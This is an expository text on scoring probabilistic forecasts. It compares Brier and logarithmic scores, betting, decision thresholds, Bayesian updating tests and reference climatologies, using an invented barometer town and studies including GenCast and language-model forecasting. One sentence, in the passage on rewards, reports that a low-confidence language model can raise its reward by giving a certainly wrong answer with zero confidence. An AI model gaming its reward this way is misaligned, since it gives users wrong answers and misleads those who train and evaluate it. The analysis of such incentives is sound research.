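### When the scores rank forecasts differently

Roulston and Smith consider an event with a true probability of 0.25 and two wrong forecasts of it, 0.05 and 0.475. The expected scores on the two-outcome scale are as follows.

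| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (the truth) | 0.188 | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 0.228 | 1.14 |
| 0.475 | 0.238 | 0.97 |

If an event has a true probability of 0.25, a forecast of 0.05 has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 0.475, because it is off by 0.2 rather than 0.225. It has a worse expected logarithmic score because it makes the event look five times less likely than it is, and is penalized 4.32 bits whenever the event happens. The forecast of 0.475 is penalized 1.07 bits when the event happens and 0.93 when it doesn't. The true probability has the best expected score under both rules, so the scores can disagree only about imperfect forecasts or about forecasters with different information.

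Two forecasts that are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions have the same expected Brier score. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that the one with the higher entropy, which is the less confident of the two, has the better expected logarithmic score. If the true probability is 0.25, for example, a forecast of 0.45 has a better expected logarithmic score than 0.05. Such pairs also tie on the expected logarithmic score only when the true probability is one half.

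The two scores rarely conflict in everyday weather forecasting. For five-day rain forecasts at De Bilt in the Netherlands, from 2008 and 2009, the weekly averages of the two skill scores almost always moved together. The forecasts beat climatology in 79.2% of weeks on the Brier score and 79.4% on the logarithmic score. But in one week the Brier skill was slightly positive (0.02) while the logarithmic skill was −0.08, and in another the signs were reversed. Larger disagreements are likely when forecasters often give probabilities near 0 or 1.

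#### A forecast of zero

The two measures disagree most when a forecast gives probability 0 to something that then happens. The Brier score for that forecast is 1, the worst possible, but the logarithmic score is infinite, and so is any average that includes it. The overconfident neighbour in the town, who forecasts 0 whenever the barometer is steady, is wrong on 20 days. The neighbour's logarithmic score is therefore infinite, although their Brier score is still much better than climatology's.

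| Forecaster | Says when falling | Says when steady | Brier score | Logarithmic score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident with barometer | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.130 | 0.606 |
| Neighbour who avoids 0 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.149 | 0.819 |
| Overconfident neighbour | 0.9 | 0 | 0.150 | infinite |
| Resident without barometer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.210 | 0.881 |

Replacing 0 with 0.01 hardly changes the neighbour's Brier score but makes the logarithmic score slightly better than climatology's. With any forecast below about 0.005, the logarithmic score would again be worse than climatology's.

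### Betting

Betting gives the infinite penalty a concrete meaning. Suppose a bookmaker sets odds from climatology, so a winning bet pays 1/0.3, or 3.33, times the stake on rain and 1/0.7, or 1.43, times the stake on a dry day. Each day, the resident bets all their wealth, dividing it between the two outcomes in proportion to their own forecast. After the barometer falls, they put 70% on rain. Their wealth is multiplied by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, if it rains and by 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, if it stays dry.

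In general, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by the gambler's probability for the outcome divided by the bookmaker's. The logarithm of this ratio is the bookmaker's ignorance minus the gambler's, so Roulston and Smith conclude that gamblers can expect to make money only if their ignorance is lower than the bookmaker's. In the town, the difference averages 0.275 bits a day, which equals the average relative entropy, so the resident's wealth would typically double every 3.6 days. The neighbour who bets nothing on rain after a steady barometer would lose everything the first time rain followed one.

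The betting interpretation also applies to the example with a true probability of 0.25. If the bookmaker sets odds from the forecast of 0.05 because it has the better Brier score, and the gambler bets according to the forecast of 0.475, the gambler gains 0.17 bits per bet. After ten bets, the gambler would typically have more than three times the original stake.

Roulston and Smith applied the score to forecasts of whether the temperature at Heathrow airport would be above or below normal for the time of year, using a 51-member ensemble and nearly two years of observations. They calculated the probabilities as if there were a 52nd member, split equally between "above" and "below", so no probability could be 0. Without a forecast, a person's ignorance is 1 bit. With the ensemble, it was about 0.63 bits up to three days ahead, enough for a gambler offered even odds to increase their wealth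 by 29% per bet. Ignorance returned to 1 bit at nine days.

A gambler can divide their wealth in any proportion and reinvest the winnings, but most people who use a weather forecast have to choose between acting and not acting.

### Decisions with different thresholds

Meteorologists often describe such a choice with the cost-loss model. A council can grit its roads at a cost C, or leave them and lose L if they freeze. Gritting is worthwhile when the probability of frost is above the council's threshold, c = C/L. In units of L, gritting on a night without frost wastes c, and failing to grit before a frost costs 1 − c more than gritting would have.

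Suppose that the forecast probability of frost was p and the roads froze. Councils with thresholds above p did not grit, and each suffered an avoidable loss of 1 − c. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sum of these losses, doubled to set the scale, is

2 ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²

This is the Brier score for that night. If each threshold instead has the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), the sum is

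∫ₚ¹ (1 − c)/(c(1 − c)) dc = ∫ₚ¹ dc/c = ln(1/p)

This is the logarithmic score in nats. The same calculation works for nights without frost. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) credits the general theorem to Schervish (1989), who showed that every sufficiently regular proper score for two outcomes is a weighted sum of this kind.

Choosing between the scores therefore also means choosing how much weight to give different users' decisions. Users with thresholds between 1% and 10% together have slightly more weight than users with thresholds between 10% and 50% under the logarithmic score, but less than a quarter as much under the Brier score. Roulston and Smith note that the logarithmic weights become infinite at thresholds of 0 and 1, where users have no real decision to make because they would always act at 0 and never act at 1.

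These weights explain why the two scores rank the forecasts of the 0.25 event differently. With the forecast of 0.05, users with thresholds between 5% and 25% don't act when they should. With the forecast of 0.475, users with thresholds between 25% and 47.5% act when they shouldn't. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so the forecast of 0.475, with the wider range, does worse. The logarithmic score gives more weight to low thresholds, so the forecast of 0.05 does worse under it.

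Real users' thresholds may not match either set of weights. Assel and others object that the Brier score includes thresholds no doctor would consider. A doctor deciding on a biopsy might act at a risk of between 5% and 20%, but would never wait for 80%. In response, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) proposes versions of both scores that average only over a plausible range. For the 0.25 event, if every threshold is between 5% and 20%, the forecast of 0.475 does no harm and the forecast of 0.05 misleads everyone. If every threshold is between 30% and 45%, the opposite is true. When the range is known, a score limited to it is better than either standard score.

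### Which score to use

The logarithmic score is the natural choice for measuring how much information forecasts add to a prior, because its resolution is the average relative entropy. In 2010 Benedetti made a more general argument for it, that a measure of forecast quality should be strictly proper, additive and local, and showed that only the logarithmic score meets all three requirements.

#### Locality

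A score is local if it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. With two outcomes, every score is local in effect, because that probability determines the other one. With three or more, the Brier score also depends on how the forecaster spread the remaining probability. Suppose it rains after one forecaster gave rain 0.64 and snow 0.36, and another gave rain 0.6, snow 0.2 and dry weather 0.2. On Brier's original scale, where lower is better, they score 0.26 and 0.24, so the second forecaster scores better despite giving rain a lower probability. Benedetti considers it illogical to judge forecasters by their probabilities for things that did not happen.

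The usual reply is that when outcomes have an order, a forecast should get some credit for being close. Someone who expected 21°C is better prepared for 20°C than someone who expected 35°C. For such quantities, many meteorologists use the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, such as "below 10°C" and "below 11°C", and so gives this credit.

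*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) argues that this score can produce odd results because it is better for outcomes near the middle of the forecast distribution, even if the forecast gave them little probability. For example, when the cold front will either reach the town or miss it, half the forecast probability is close to 10°C and half is close to 18°C. The score is 2.06°C if the temperature is 10°C, but a better 1.86°C if it is 14°C, which the forecast practically ruled out. The logarithmic score is much worse for 14°C, at about 46 bits compared with 1.3 bits for 10°C.

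The two scores also penalize forecasts with the wrong spread differently. Suppose the temperature has a true standard deviation of 4°C and two forecasters have the right mean, but one gives a standard deviation of 8°C and the other 2°C. Relative entropy penalizes the wide forecast by 0.46 bits and the narrow one by 1.16 bits. Under the continuous ranked probability score, the penalty for the wide forecast is twice that for the narrow one. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) proves that this score always penalizes the narrow forecast less in such pairs, whatever the shape of the distribution.

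The same pattern appeared among real forecasters of Covid-19 deaths in the United States. The combined forecast of all the teams ranked first on both scores. One team ranked sixth on the logarithmic score and second on the other, while another ranked fourth on the logarithmic score and eighth on the other. Forecasters with relatively wide distributions generally ranked at least as high on the logarithmic score as on the other.

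#### Additivity

The probability of a sequence of events is the product of the probabilities of each event given the earlier ones, and logarithms turn products into sums. The logarithmic score for a week's weather is therefore the sum of the daily scores, so the total is the same whether the forecaster presents the week as one forecast or seven. The Brier score for the week is generally not the sum of the daily Brier scores.

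Scores in bits can also be added across forecasts of different quantities. Lawson (2025), in *A Probabilistic WxChallenge Proposal*, proposed new games for an American student forecasting contest, in which players would earn bits for improving on a computer forecast. Their scores for temperature, wind and rain could then be added without converting between degrees, knots and inches. A journal rejected the proposal after mixed reviews, but the advantage of being able to add scores doesn't depend on the details of the games.

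#### Infinite penalties and small probabilities

The main argument for the Brier score is that it limits the penalty for any one forecast. The economist Reinhard Selten, who defended the quadratic score in 1998, considered it unacceptable that a single forecast of 0 for an event that then happened could outweigh everything else a forecaster had done. Roulston and Smith reply that forecasters should not give a probability of 0. They cite "Cromwell's rule", named after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

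Real forecasters often break this rule by giving probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) uses the Brier score to rank people who made online predictions, and notes that a logarithmic score would have required changing such forecasts, which were not uncommon. The choice of replacement is arbitrary but affects the score. If an analyst replaces 0 with one in a thousand, a failed forecast scores about 10 bits, and with one in a million it scores about 20. *RCProb* (2026), which tests rules for classifying data, reports the Brier score beside the logarithmic one partly because the Brier score does not depend on such changes.

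Jewson, in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that the score's mild treatment of such forecasts is a fault. Jewson calls it "a disaster" to forecast 0 for an event with a 10% chance, although that forecast has a better expected Brier score than 25%, and concludes that meteorologists should stop using the score. Likewise, for an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance, a forecast of 0 has a better expected score than a forecast of 1 in 400. The argument is strong for rare and dangerous events, where most people would act on a small probability, but weaker if nobody would act on a chance below 10%, since the forecast of 0 would then mislead no one.

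Above a certain level of confidence, the Brier score hardly distinguishes between forecasts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the penalties for a failed forecast of 0.99 as 0.98 on the Brier score and 4.6 nats (6.6 bits) on the logarithmic score. Raising the failed forecast to 0.9999 barely changes the Brier penalty but doubles the logarithmic one. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous.

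The scores also differ as training targets. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) argues that a model will learn more useful distinctions when trained on the logarithmic score than on the Brier score, because the logarithmic score's entropy curve bends more sharply at every probability. The paper adds that this depends on how the scores are scaled. If both curves are stretched to the same maximum height, the Brier curve bends more sharply between about 24% and 76%.

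The Brier score can be the better choice when a score is combined with another reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) studied language models that receive one point for a correct answer and a further reward for stating their confidence accurately. If a model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward under the Brier score always rises with the chance that its answer is correct. Under the logarithmic score in nats, the expected reward falls as that chance rises from 0 to about 27%, so a model with low confidence in every answer can do better by giving one that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence in it.

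## How should a forecast move when evidence arrives?

Bayes' rule combines the prior with the likelihoods, which are the probabilities of the evidence if the event is coming and if it isn't. A forecaster can neglect the prior or the likelihoods, and the Brier score measures how much each mistake worsens the forecast.

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, the probability of rain divided by the probability of a dry day. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. In the invented town, the barometer fell before 7/9 of the rainy days and 1/7 of the dry ones, so a falling barometer multiplies the odds of rain by 49/9, or 5.44. A steady barometer multiplies them by 7/27, or 0.26. The prior odds are 3 to 7, so the posterior odds are 7 to 3 after a fall and 1 to 9 after a steady reading, which correspond to the usual forecasts of 0.7 and 0.1.

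A resident who ignores the barometer forecasts a 0.3 chance of rain every day and gets a Brier score of 0.21. A second resident knows how the barometer behaves before rainy and dry days but forgets that dry days are more common. Starting from even odds, this resident forecasts 0.845 when the barometer falls and 0.206 when it is steady. Both forecasts are too high, and the resident's Brier score is 0.144. A third resident, who uses both the prior and the barometer, gets 0.13. Their logarithmic scores, in the same order, are 0.881, 0.677 and 0.606 bits.

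Neglecting the evidence is a worse mistake here than neglecting the prior, but the reverse can be true for rare events. Suppose the barometer has the same likelihoods for violent storms, which occur on 2% of days. The correct forecast is 0.1 after a falling barometer and about 0.005 after a steady one. Someone who starts from even odds still forecasts 0.845 and 0.206, for a Brier score of 0.139. Ignoring the barometer and always forecasting 0.02 scores 0.0196, about seven times better, and using both the base rate and the barometer scores 0.0184.

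### The expected posterior equals the prior

Before looking at the barometer, the resident can list the possible readings, the forecast that would follow each one, and the probability of each reading. The average of these forecasts is always the prior:

Σ P(e) × P(rain | e) = Σ P(rain and e) = P(rain)

The sum is over every possible piece of evidence e. In the town it is (1/3) × 0.7 + (2/3) × 0.1 = 0.3. Anyone who expects the barometer to raise the forecast to 0.4 on average should already forecast 0.4 before looking at it. Mathematicians call a sequence of forecasts a martingale if each forecast equals the expected value of the next.

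Only the average change has to be zero. The barometer is steady on two evenings out of three, so the resident can be fairly confident that tonight's forecast will go down. The possible rise of 0.4 is half as likely as the possible fall of 0.2 but twice as large, so the average change is still zero. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. If the chance of a gaffe is 10% a day and three days remain, his chance of winning is 0.729. It will probably rise to 0.81, then 0.9, then 1. This steady climb is correct, though it looks like a failure to update, because each day also carried a 10% chance of a fall to zero.

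### Movement and uncertainty

The martingale property also determines how far a forecast should move. For a prior q and a posterior p, the squared movement is (p − q)² and the fall in uncertainty is q(1 − q) − p(1 − p). Subtracting the fall from the movement leaves

(p − q)² − [q(1 − q) − p(1 − p)] = (1 − 2q)(p − q)

The average of p − q is zero, so the right-hand side averages zero too. The expected squared movement of a probability therefore equals the expected fall in p(1 − p).

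A falling barometer moves the town's forecast by 0.4, a squared movement of 0.16, but leaves p(1 − p) at 0.21. A steady barometer produces a squared movement of 0.04 and lowers p(1 − p) by 0.12. Weighted by how often each reading occurs, the squared movement and the reduction in p(1 − p) both average 0.08, which is also the resolution of the resident's forecasts.

We can treat the next day's weather as a final piece of evidence that moves the forecast to 0 or 1. The square of that last move is the forecast's Brier score, which averages 0.13. The expected total of the squared moves is then 0.08 + 0.13 = 0.21, the uncertainty of the prior. More instruments would split the 0.21 into more steps but would not change the total.

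Similarly, for information measures, average relative entropy equals the average fall in entropy, as derived earlier. Both are 0.275 bits for the barometer. Observing the weather then removes the rest of climatology's 0.881 bits of entropy, an average of 0.606 bits.

#### Which measures belong together

Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, give the general theory. They call a measure of uncertainty valid if it equals what some decision-maker loses by not knowing the answer, and a measure of information valid if it equals what some decision-maker gains from the change in belief. Each valid measure of uncertainty is paired with its own measure of information, so that the expected information from any source of evidence equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The Brier score's entropy and divergence form one such pair, and the logarithmic score's form another.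 The equality fails when the two measures come from different pairs.

The theory also covers ordinary decisions. Suppose the resident counts carrying an umbrella as a loss of 0.2 and getting wet as a loss of 1, and so carries one whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. Without the barometer, the resident always carries it and wastes 0.2 on the 70% of days that are dry, so the expected loss from not knowing the weather is 0.14. The barometer reduces this to 0.073, so its average value to the resident is 0.067.

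Frankel and Kamenica prove that a measure of information is valid exactly when it is zero if beliefs do not change, is never negative, and has an expected total that does not depend on the order in which the evidence arrives. Absolute distance, |p − q|, fails the last condition. If the resident goes straight from the prior to the outcome, the expected absolute movement is 0.42. If the resident looks at the barometer on the way, it is 0.527, although the resident ends up knowing the same thing. Expected squared movement is 0.21 by either route, and expected relative entropy is 0.881 bits. On average, the relative entropies of successive steps add up to that of the direct move, though they need not on a particular day.

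Frankel and Kamenica show that if someone pays a forecaster for each revision, valid measures are the only payment rules that never give the forecaster a reason to hold back news.

### A test for excess movement

Augenblick and Rabin (2021) used the identity to test whether people revise their forecasts rationally. The test uses only the sequence of forecasts, so it doesn't require knowing what the right forecast would have been. If, over many forecasts, movement is larger than the fall in uncertainty, the forecaster changes their mind too much for what they learn.

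The table applies the test to six residents of the town, who all say 0.3 before looking at the barometer. Counting the barometer twice means squaring its likelihood ratio, and giving it half weight means taking the square root. Counting the prior twice means squaring the prior odds.

| How the resident updates | Says when falling | Says when steady | Squared movement | Fall in p(1 − p) | Brier score |
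|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.130 |
| Forgets the prior | 0.845 | 0.206 | 0.105 | 0.057 | 0.144 |
| Counts the barometer twice | 0.927 | 0.028 | 0.180 | 0.169 | 0.151 |
| Counts the barometer by half | 0.5 | 0.179 | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.148 |
| Counts the prior twice | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.057 | 0.098 | 0.145 |
| Ignores the barometer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |

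Forecasts move too much when forecasters neglect the prior or overreact to evidence, and too little when they overweight the prior or underreact to evidence. Augenblick and Rabin prove this for a single symmetric signal whenever the prior is correct and not one half.

The resident who ignores the barometer has the worst score in the table but passes the test, because a forecast that never moves also never reduces uncertainty. The test also detects nothing when the prior is one half, because the factor 1 − 2q is then zero. It detects a tendency to drift towards one half or away from it. For example, the resident who forgets the prior has an average forecast of 0.42 instead of 0.3.

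A well-calibrated forecaster can still fail the test. Augenblick and Rabin imagine someone who bases each forecast only on the latest signal. Each forecast may match how often the event happens after that signal, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts keep swinging instead of settling.

A single sequence of forecasts is enough to raise suspicion if it swings widely. Someone who starts at 50%, updates by Bayes' rule and eventually learns the answer has less than a 5% chance of a total squared movement above 2.07. About a dozen swings between 30% and 70% would exceed 2.07. No similar limit exists for small movements, as the politician's slow climb shows.

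#### Forecasters, an algorithm and a betting market

In their 2019 working paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sets of data.

| Forecasts | Events | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers on geopolitical events, 2011–2014 | 291 | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs algorithm on baseball games, 2006–2010 | 11,753 | 0.931 |
| Betfair odds on sports matches, 2006–2014 | 286,257 | 1.046 |

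The volunteers moved their forecasts 20% too much. Random error in reporting also adds movement, but it could explain the whole excess only if its standard deviation were about 0.13 for forecasts near 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausibly high. Excess movement was also a stable trait, with a correlation of 0.71 between the first and second halves of the year among people who made more forecasts than average. The organisers paid the volunteers for taking part, not for accuracy, so people with more at stake might do better.

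FanGraphs, a baseball statistics website, estimates a team's chance of winning from past games in similar situations. Its forecasts moved slightly too little. One possible reason is that baseball had changed since those games were played. Another is that the algorithm can use a fact, such as an earlier score, and then drop it when the situation changes.

The betting market came closest to the ideal. After Augenblick and Rabin removed trades smaller than 1% of the average size, its ratio was 1.012. They suggest that markets may dampen the excess movement of individuals.

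### Why free evidence should help

In 1967 I. J. Good, who had proposed the logarithmic score, proved that a Bayesian never expects to do worse by using free evidence. For forecasts the proof is short. After any barometer reading the resident could still say 0.3, but under a proper score the posterior's expected score is at least as good as that of any other forecast. This is true after every reading, so it is true on average. Under a strictly proper score, the expected gain is zero only if no reading would change the forecast. Frankel and Kamenica's theory contains the same result, because no source of evidence can raise the expected value of a valid measure of uncertainty.

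The guarantee applies to the expected score, not to the score on each day. The barometer falls on 30 dry days and stays steady on 20 rainy days. On those 50 days out of 300, the resident with the barometer scores worse than someone who always says 0.3.

The likelihoods must also be right. Suppose the barometer breaks and now falls on a third of evenings whatever the weather. A resident who doesn't know this still forecasts 0.7 when it falls and 0.1 when it doesn't, and expects to score 0.13 on average but actually scores 0.29. That is 0.08 worse than ignoring the barometer, the same amount by which the working barometer improved the score.

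Finally, the resident should not count the same evidence more than once. Suppose that after seeing the barometer fall, the resident hears a neighbour and a radio presenter each predict rain, both relying on the same barometer. Treating all three as independent gives a forecast of 0.986. Doing this every evening gives a Brier score of 0.163 and a logarithmic score of 1.096 bits. Ignoring the barometer gives 0.21 and 0.881 bits, so counting the evidence three times is better on the Brier score but worse on the logarithmic score.

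News reports often repeat one another, so automated forecasters face this problem too. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tests a system in which a large language model rates how well each piece of evidence fits each outcome, and a formula then applies Bayes' rule. The formula raises each likelihood to the power 0.35 to correct for overconfidence. With this correction, a falling barometer would raise the town's chance of rain from 0.3 to only 0.44. Asking the model directly for the strength of the evidence worked worse, because its answers were too large and often in the wrong direction.

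### Recent tests on people and language models

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in experiments and in betting and financial markets that people react too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones. Correcting every forecast for overreaction would therefore worsen those that respond to strong signals.

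Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied the movement test to a nationally representative survey of the wages people expected to earn. For an estimate of a quantity, the expected squared movement should equal the expected fall in variance. The respondents' beliefs moved 5.18 times as much as their uncertainty fell. Brown and Chan's simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Respondents also revised their expectations more after higher-than-expected offers.

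#### Entrenchment and overreaction in language models

In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about academic papers. A separate model estimated the probability expressed at each step of the reasoning. The researchers then regressed the change in probability on the starting probability. For a Bayesian the slope is zero. It was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups in which a model reasoned alone, so high probabilities tended to rise relative to low ones, a pattern the researchers call entrenchment.

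On forecasting questions the average slope was 0.037. At that slope, if the forecasts for two questions start 0.5 apart, the gap widens by almost 0.02 on average with each step of reasoning. Set-ups with slopes further from zero had worse Brier scores. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero. These models were mostly reasoning about information they already had, so we can learn little from the experiment about how they respond to new evidence.

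Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, tested that response and found the opposite error. Five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose chemistry and biology experiments in batches and saw the results of each batch before choosing the next. Another model used their reasoning to estimate how likely they thought each ingredient was to be in the best combination. All five overreacted to the results, whether or not the prompt included the chemical background. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds.

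Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in both tests. If a noisy measurement puts today's belief too high, the next measurement will probably be lower even if the belief has not changed, so a rational forecaster appears to overreact. In a simulation of a perfect Bayesian with noisy measurements, the usual method gave a slope of −0.035, and the corrected method gave 0.002. The models' overreaction remained after the correction. Noise cannot explain He and colleagues' positive slopes either, because it pushes the slope down. More likely, models stay too close to their earlier opinions when they only reason further, but give too much weight to new data.

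#### Responses to news

Small language models seem to underreact to news. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) matched questions from the forecasting website Metaculus with news articles, making 1,613 pairs. They asked models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters for a probability before and after reading the article, and compared the change with the change in the Metaculus crowd forecast. The models often moved in the right direction but not far enough.

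*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that the main results do not directly compare how far the models' forecasts moved with how far the crowd's did. The crowd could also read everything else published between the two dates, so it may have had good reason to move further than a model that saw one article.

Larger language models may also follow Bayes' rule more closely. *Hearsay or Fact?* describes a 2025 experiment in which Imran and colleagues extracted priors, likelihoods and posteriors from the probabilities that models assign to words. Across five families of models, how closely these fitted Bayes' rule had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

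Good's theorem suggests a simpler check, which is whether forecasts improve as evidence accumulates. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), agents searched for evidence and rewrote a summary of their beliefs as they went, and their Brier scores generally improved between the first summary and the last. This improvement doesn't show that each revision was the right size. In the town, the resident who overreacts to the barometer and the one who underreacts both score better than the one who ignores it.

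## How does the choice of prior change the verdict?

A skill score or a relative entropy measures a forecast against a reference, so the same forecasts can look excellent or mediocre depending on the reference. In the invented town, the resident with the barometer has a Brier score of 0.13 and a logarithmic score of 0.606 bits. The table compares these scores with those of four possible references.

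| Reference | Reference's Brier score | Resident's Brier skill | Resident's gain in logarithmic score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probability picked at random each day | 0.333 | 0.61 | 0.836 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.394 |
| Climatology (always 0.3) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.275 |
| Today's weather (0.65 after rain, 0.15 after a dry day) | 0.158 | 0.17 | 0.101 |

For the two constant references, the gain in bits is also the average relative entropy of the forecasts from the reference.

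The last row is a version of persistence, the forecast that today's weather will continue. JWGFVR lists persistence among the usual references, along with random chance and climatology. Plain persistence gives tomorrow a 100% chance of the same weather as today. In the town, this is right on 79% of days, but its Brier score is 0.21, no better than climatology, and its logarithmic score is infinite. Replacing the 100% with realistic probabilities makes persistence a much harder reference to beat.

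A forecaster who gives a probability of 0.5 every day has a skill of 0.25 against random guesses and −0.19 against climatology. Jolliffe and Stephenson conclude that there is no unique benchmark for "no skill". They suggest either requiring a forecast to beat the best score any unskilled forecast could get, or dropping the word "skill" and comparing scores.

### Two towns with different climates

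Suppose it rains on 10% of days in one town and 90% in another. A forecaster with no instruments quotes each town's rate every day and gets a Brier score of 0.09 in both. An analyst who pools the two records finds rain on half of all days, so the reference forecast is 0.5, which scores 0.25. The forecaster's skill is then 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64, and the average relative entropy is 0.53 bits. If the reference is each town's own rate instead, the skill and the relative entropy are both zero.

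This forecaster's pooled skill of 0.64 is far higher than that of the resident with the barometer, whose skill is 0.38, although only the resident can distinguish one day from another. The 0.64 measures the value of knowing which town the forecast is for. That would help a traveller who didn't know which town they were going to, but people who live in either town already know where they are.

Pooling also hides real differences between forecasters. Suppose one forecaster reduces the Brier score in both towns by 20%, to 0.072, and another by 10%, to 0.081. The first is twice as skilful as the second when measured against the local rates, with a skill of 0.20 compared with 0.10, but they look almost equal against the pooled rate, with skills of 0.71 and 0.68.

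Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, demonstrated the effect with an imaginary planet that has two small islands and no predictable weather. For each setting, they simulated 40,000 days, drawing each island's daily temperature from its own normal distribution and an ensemble of 100 forecasts independently from the same distribution. The event was a temperature above zero. The forecasts contained only climatology, but their Brier skill rose as the islands' average temperatures moved apart. When the averages are about 2.6 standard deviations apart, the event has a 90% chance on one island and a 10% chance on the other, as in the two towns, and the skill is about 0.64.

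The effect is large in real forecasts too. Hamill and Juras examined 25 winters of forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the United States. They used the equitable threat score, which rates yes-or-no forecasts from about 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The score was 0.415 when they pooled all locations, but about 0.28 when they sorted the locations into six groups by how often such rain falls, scored each group and averaged the results.

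#### Remedies and their costs

Comparing each place with its own climatology removes the false skill, but the analyst still has to decide how to combine places. Suppose that forecasts have a skill of 0.5 in a town where it rains on half of all days and 0 in a desert where it rains on 1%. Adding the two Brier scores and comparing the sum with that of the two local reference scores gives a skill of 0.48. The desert has little effect on this result because its reference score is only 0.01, compared with 0.25 in the town. Averaging the two skills gives 0.25. Hamill and Juras prefer the average, though they warn that a few extreme values can distort it when each place has few forecasts.

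Small samples also make it hard to estimate the local rate. If the town's record covered only 30 days and the analyst took the rain frequency from those same days, climatology would score 0.203 on average instead of 0.21, making the forecaster look slightly worse by comparison. With a frequency from 30 other days, climatology would average 0.217 and the forecaster would look slightly better.

Another remedy is to choose an event that is equally common everywhere, such as a day warmer than the local median. *QuantWeather* (2026), which describes a system for forecasting rain several weeks ahead, sets its rainfall categories from the historical record so that each has about the same climatological probability. But this changes the question, and a farmer who needs 5 mm of rain may have little use for the probability that rainfall will exceed its local 90th percentile.

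Hamill and Juras also recommend scoring climatology itself before scoring any model. If the result is not zero, the reference is at fault.

### The reference in the GenCast study

GenCast is an AI weather model from Google DeepMind that produces ensembles of global forecasts. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) compares it with ENS, the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Some of the tests concern extremes, such as temperatures above the 99th or 99.99th percentile. The Brier skill scores in these tests use a single reference probability for the whole globe and the whole year, equal to the event's frequency in the 2019 test data.

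Price and colleagues use a global reference, but they set the thresholds separately for each location. Over the long run, a temperature above the local 99th percentile is as rare in Cairo as in Oslo, so differences between places add little false skill, unlike in the two-town example. The thresholds do not vary with the season or the hour, though, so a forecaster gets credit for knowing that extreme heat usually comes on summer afternoons.

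The size of this credit depends on how rare the event is. Suppose that extreme heat occurs only on summer afternoons, which make up a sixteenth of the year. The chance of exceeding the 99th percentile is then 16% at those times and 0 at all others, and a forecaster who knew only the date and time would have a Brier skill of 0.15. For the 99.99th percentile, the same knowledge raises the chance on summer afternoons from 0.01% to 0.16%, and the Brier skill is only 0.0015. This effect therefore barely changes the absolute Brier figures for the rarest events. The logarithmic score responds to the sixteenfold change in probability, so it would improve by 51% for the 99th percentile and 27% for the 99.99th.

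If two models use the same reference, a weak one shrinks the gap between their skill scores but cannot change their order, because skill always falls as the Brier score rises. In the GenCast study, however, the two models do not have exactly the same reference or outcomes. Price and colleagues checked GenCast against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and ENS against the European Centre's operational weather estimates. They consider this fair because each model starts from the kind of data it is checked against.

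In *HealDA* (2026), changing only the dataset used for checking shifted the apparent skill of ensembles by nearly a day of lead time, and the paper recommends one common dataset for all models. It focuses on unusually smooth datasets produced by AI systems, so the size of the shift may not apply to GenCast. Price and colleagues also tested tropical cyclone forecasts against ENS's own dataset, and GenCast still did better at lead times of more than one day. Their ranking of the models is therefore better supported than any single skill figure.

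The main evaluation of GenCast uses ENS as the reference instead of climatology. On the continuous ranked probability score, GenCast was significantly better than ENS for 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time.

### When the climate itself changes

In a warming climate, the long-run frequency of a hot summer depends on the year. DelSole and Tippett point out that, under the usual definition, climatology for 2050 already includes the warming expected by then. A correct forecast that 2050 will be hotter than today would therefore show no predictability, just as a forecast that winter will be colder than summer shows none. They find this unsatisfying, given how much people want to know about climate change.

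Their solution uses two climatologies. Let r be the climatology when the forecaster makes the forecast, q the climatology at the date it refers to, and p the forecast. For every outcome,

log₂(p/r) = log₂(p/q) + log₂(q/r)

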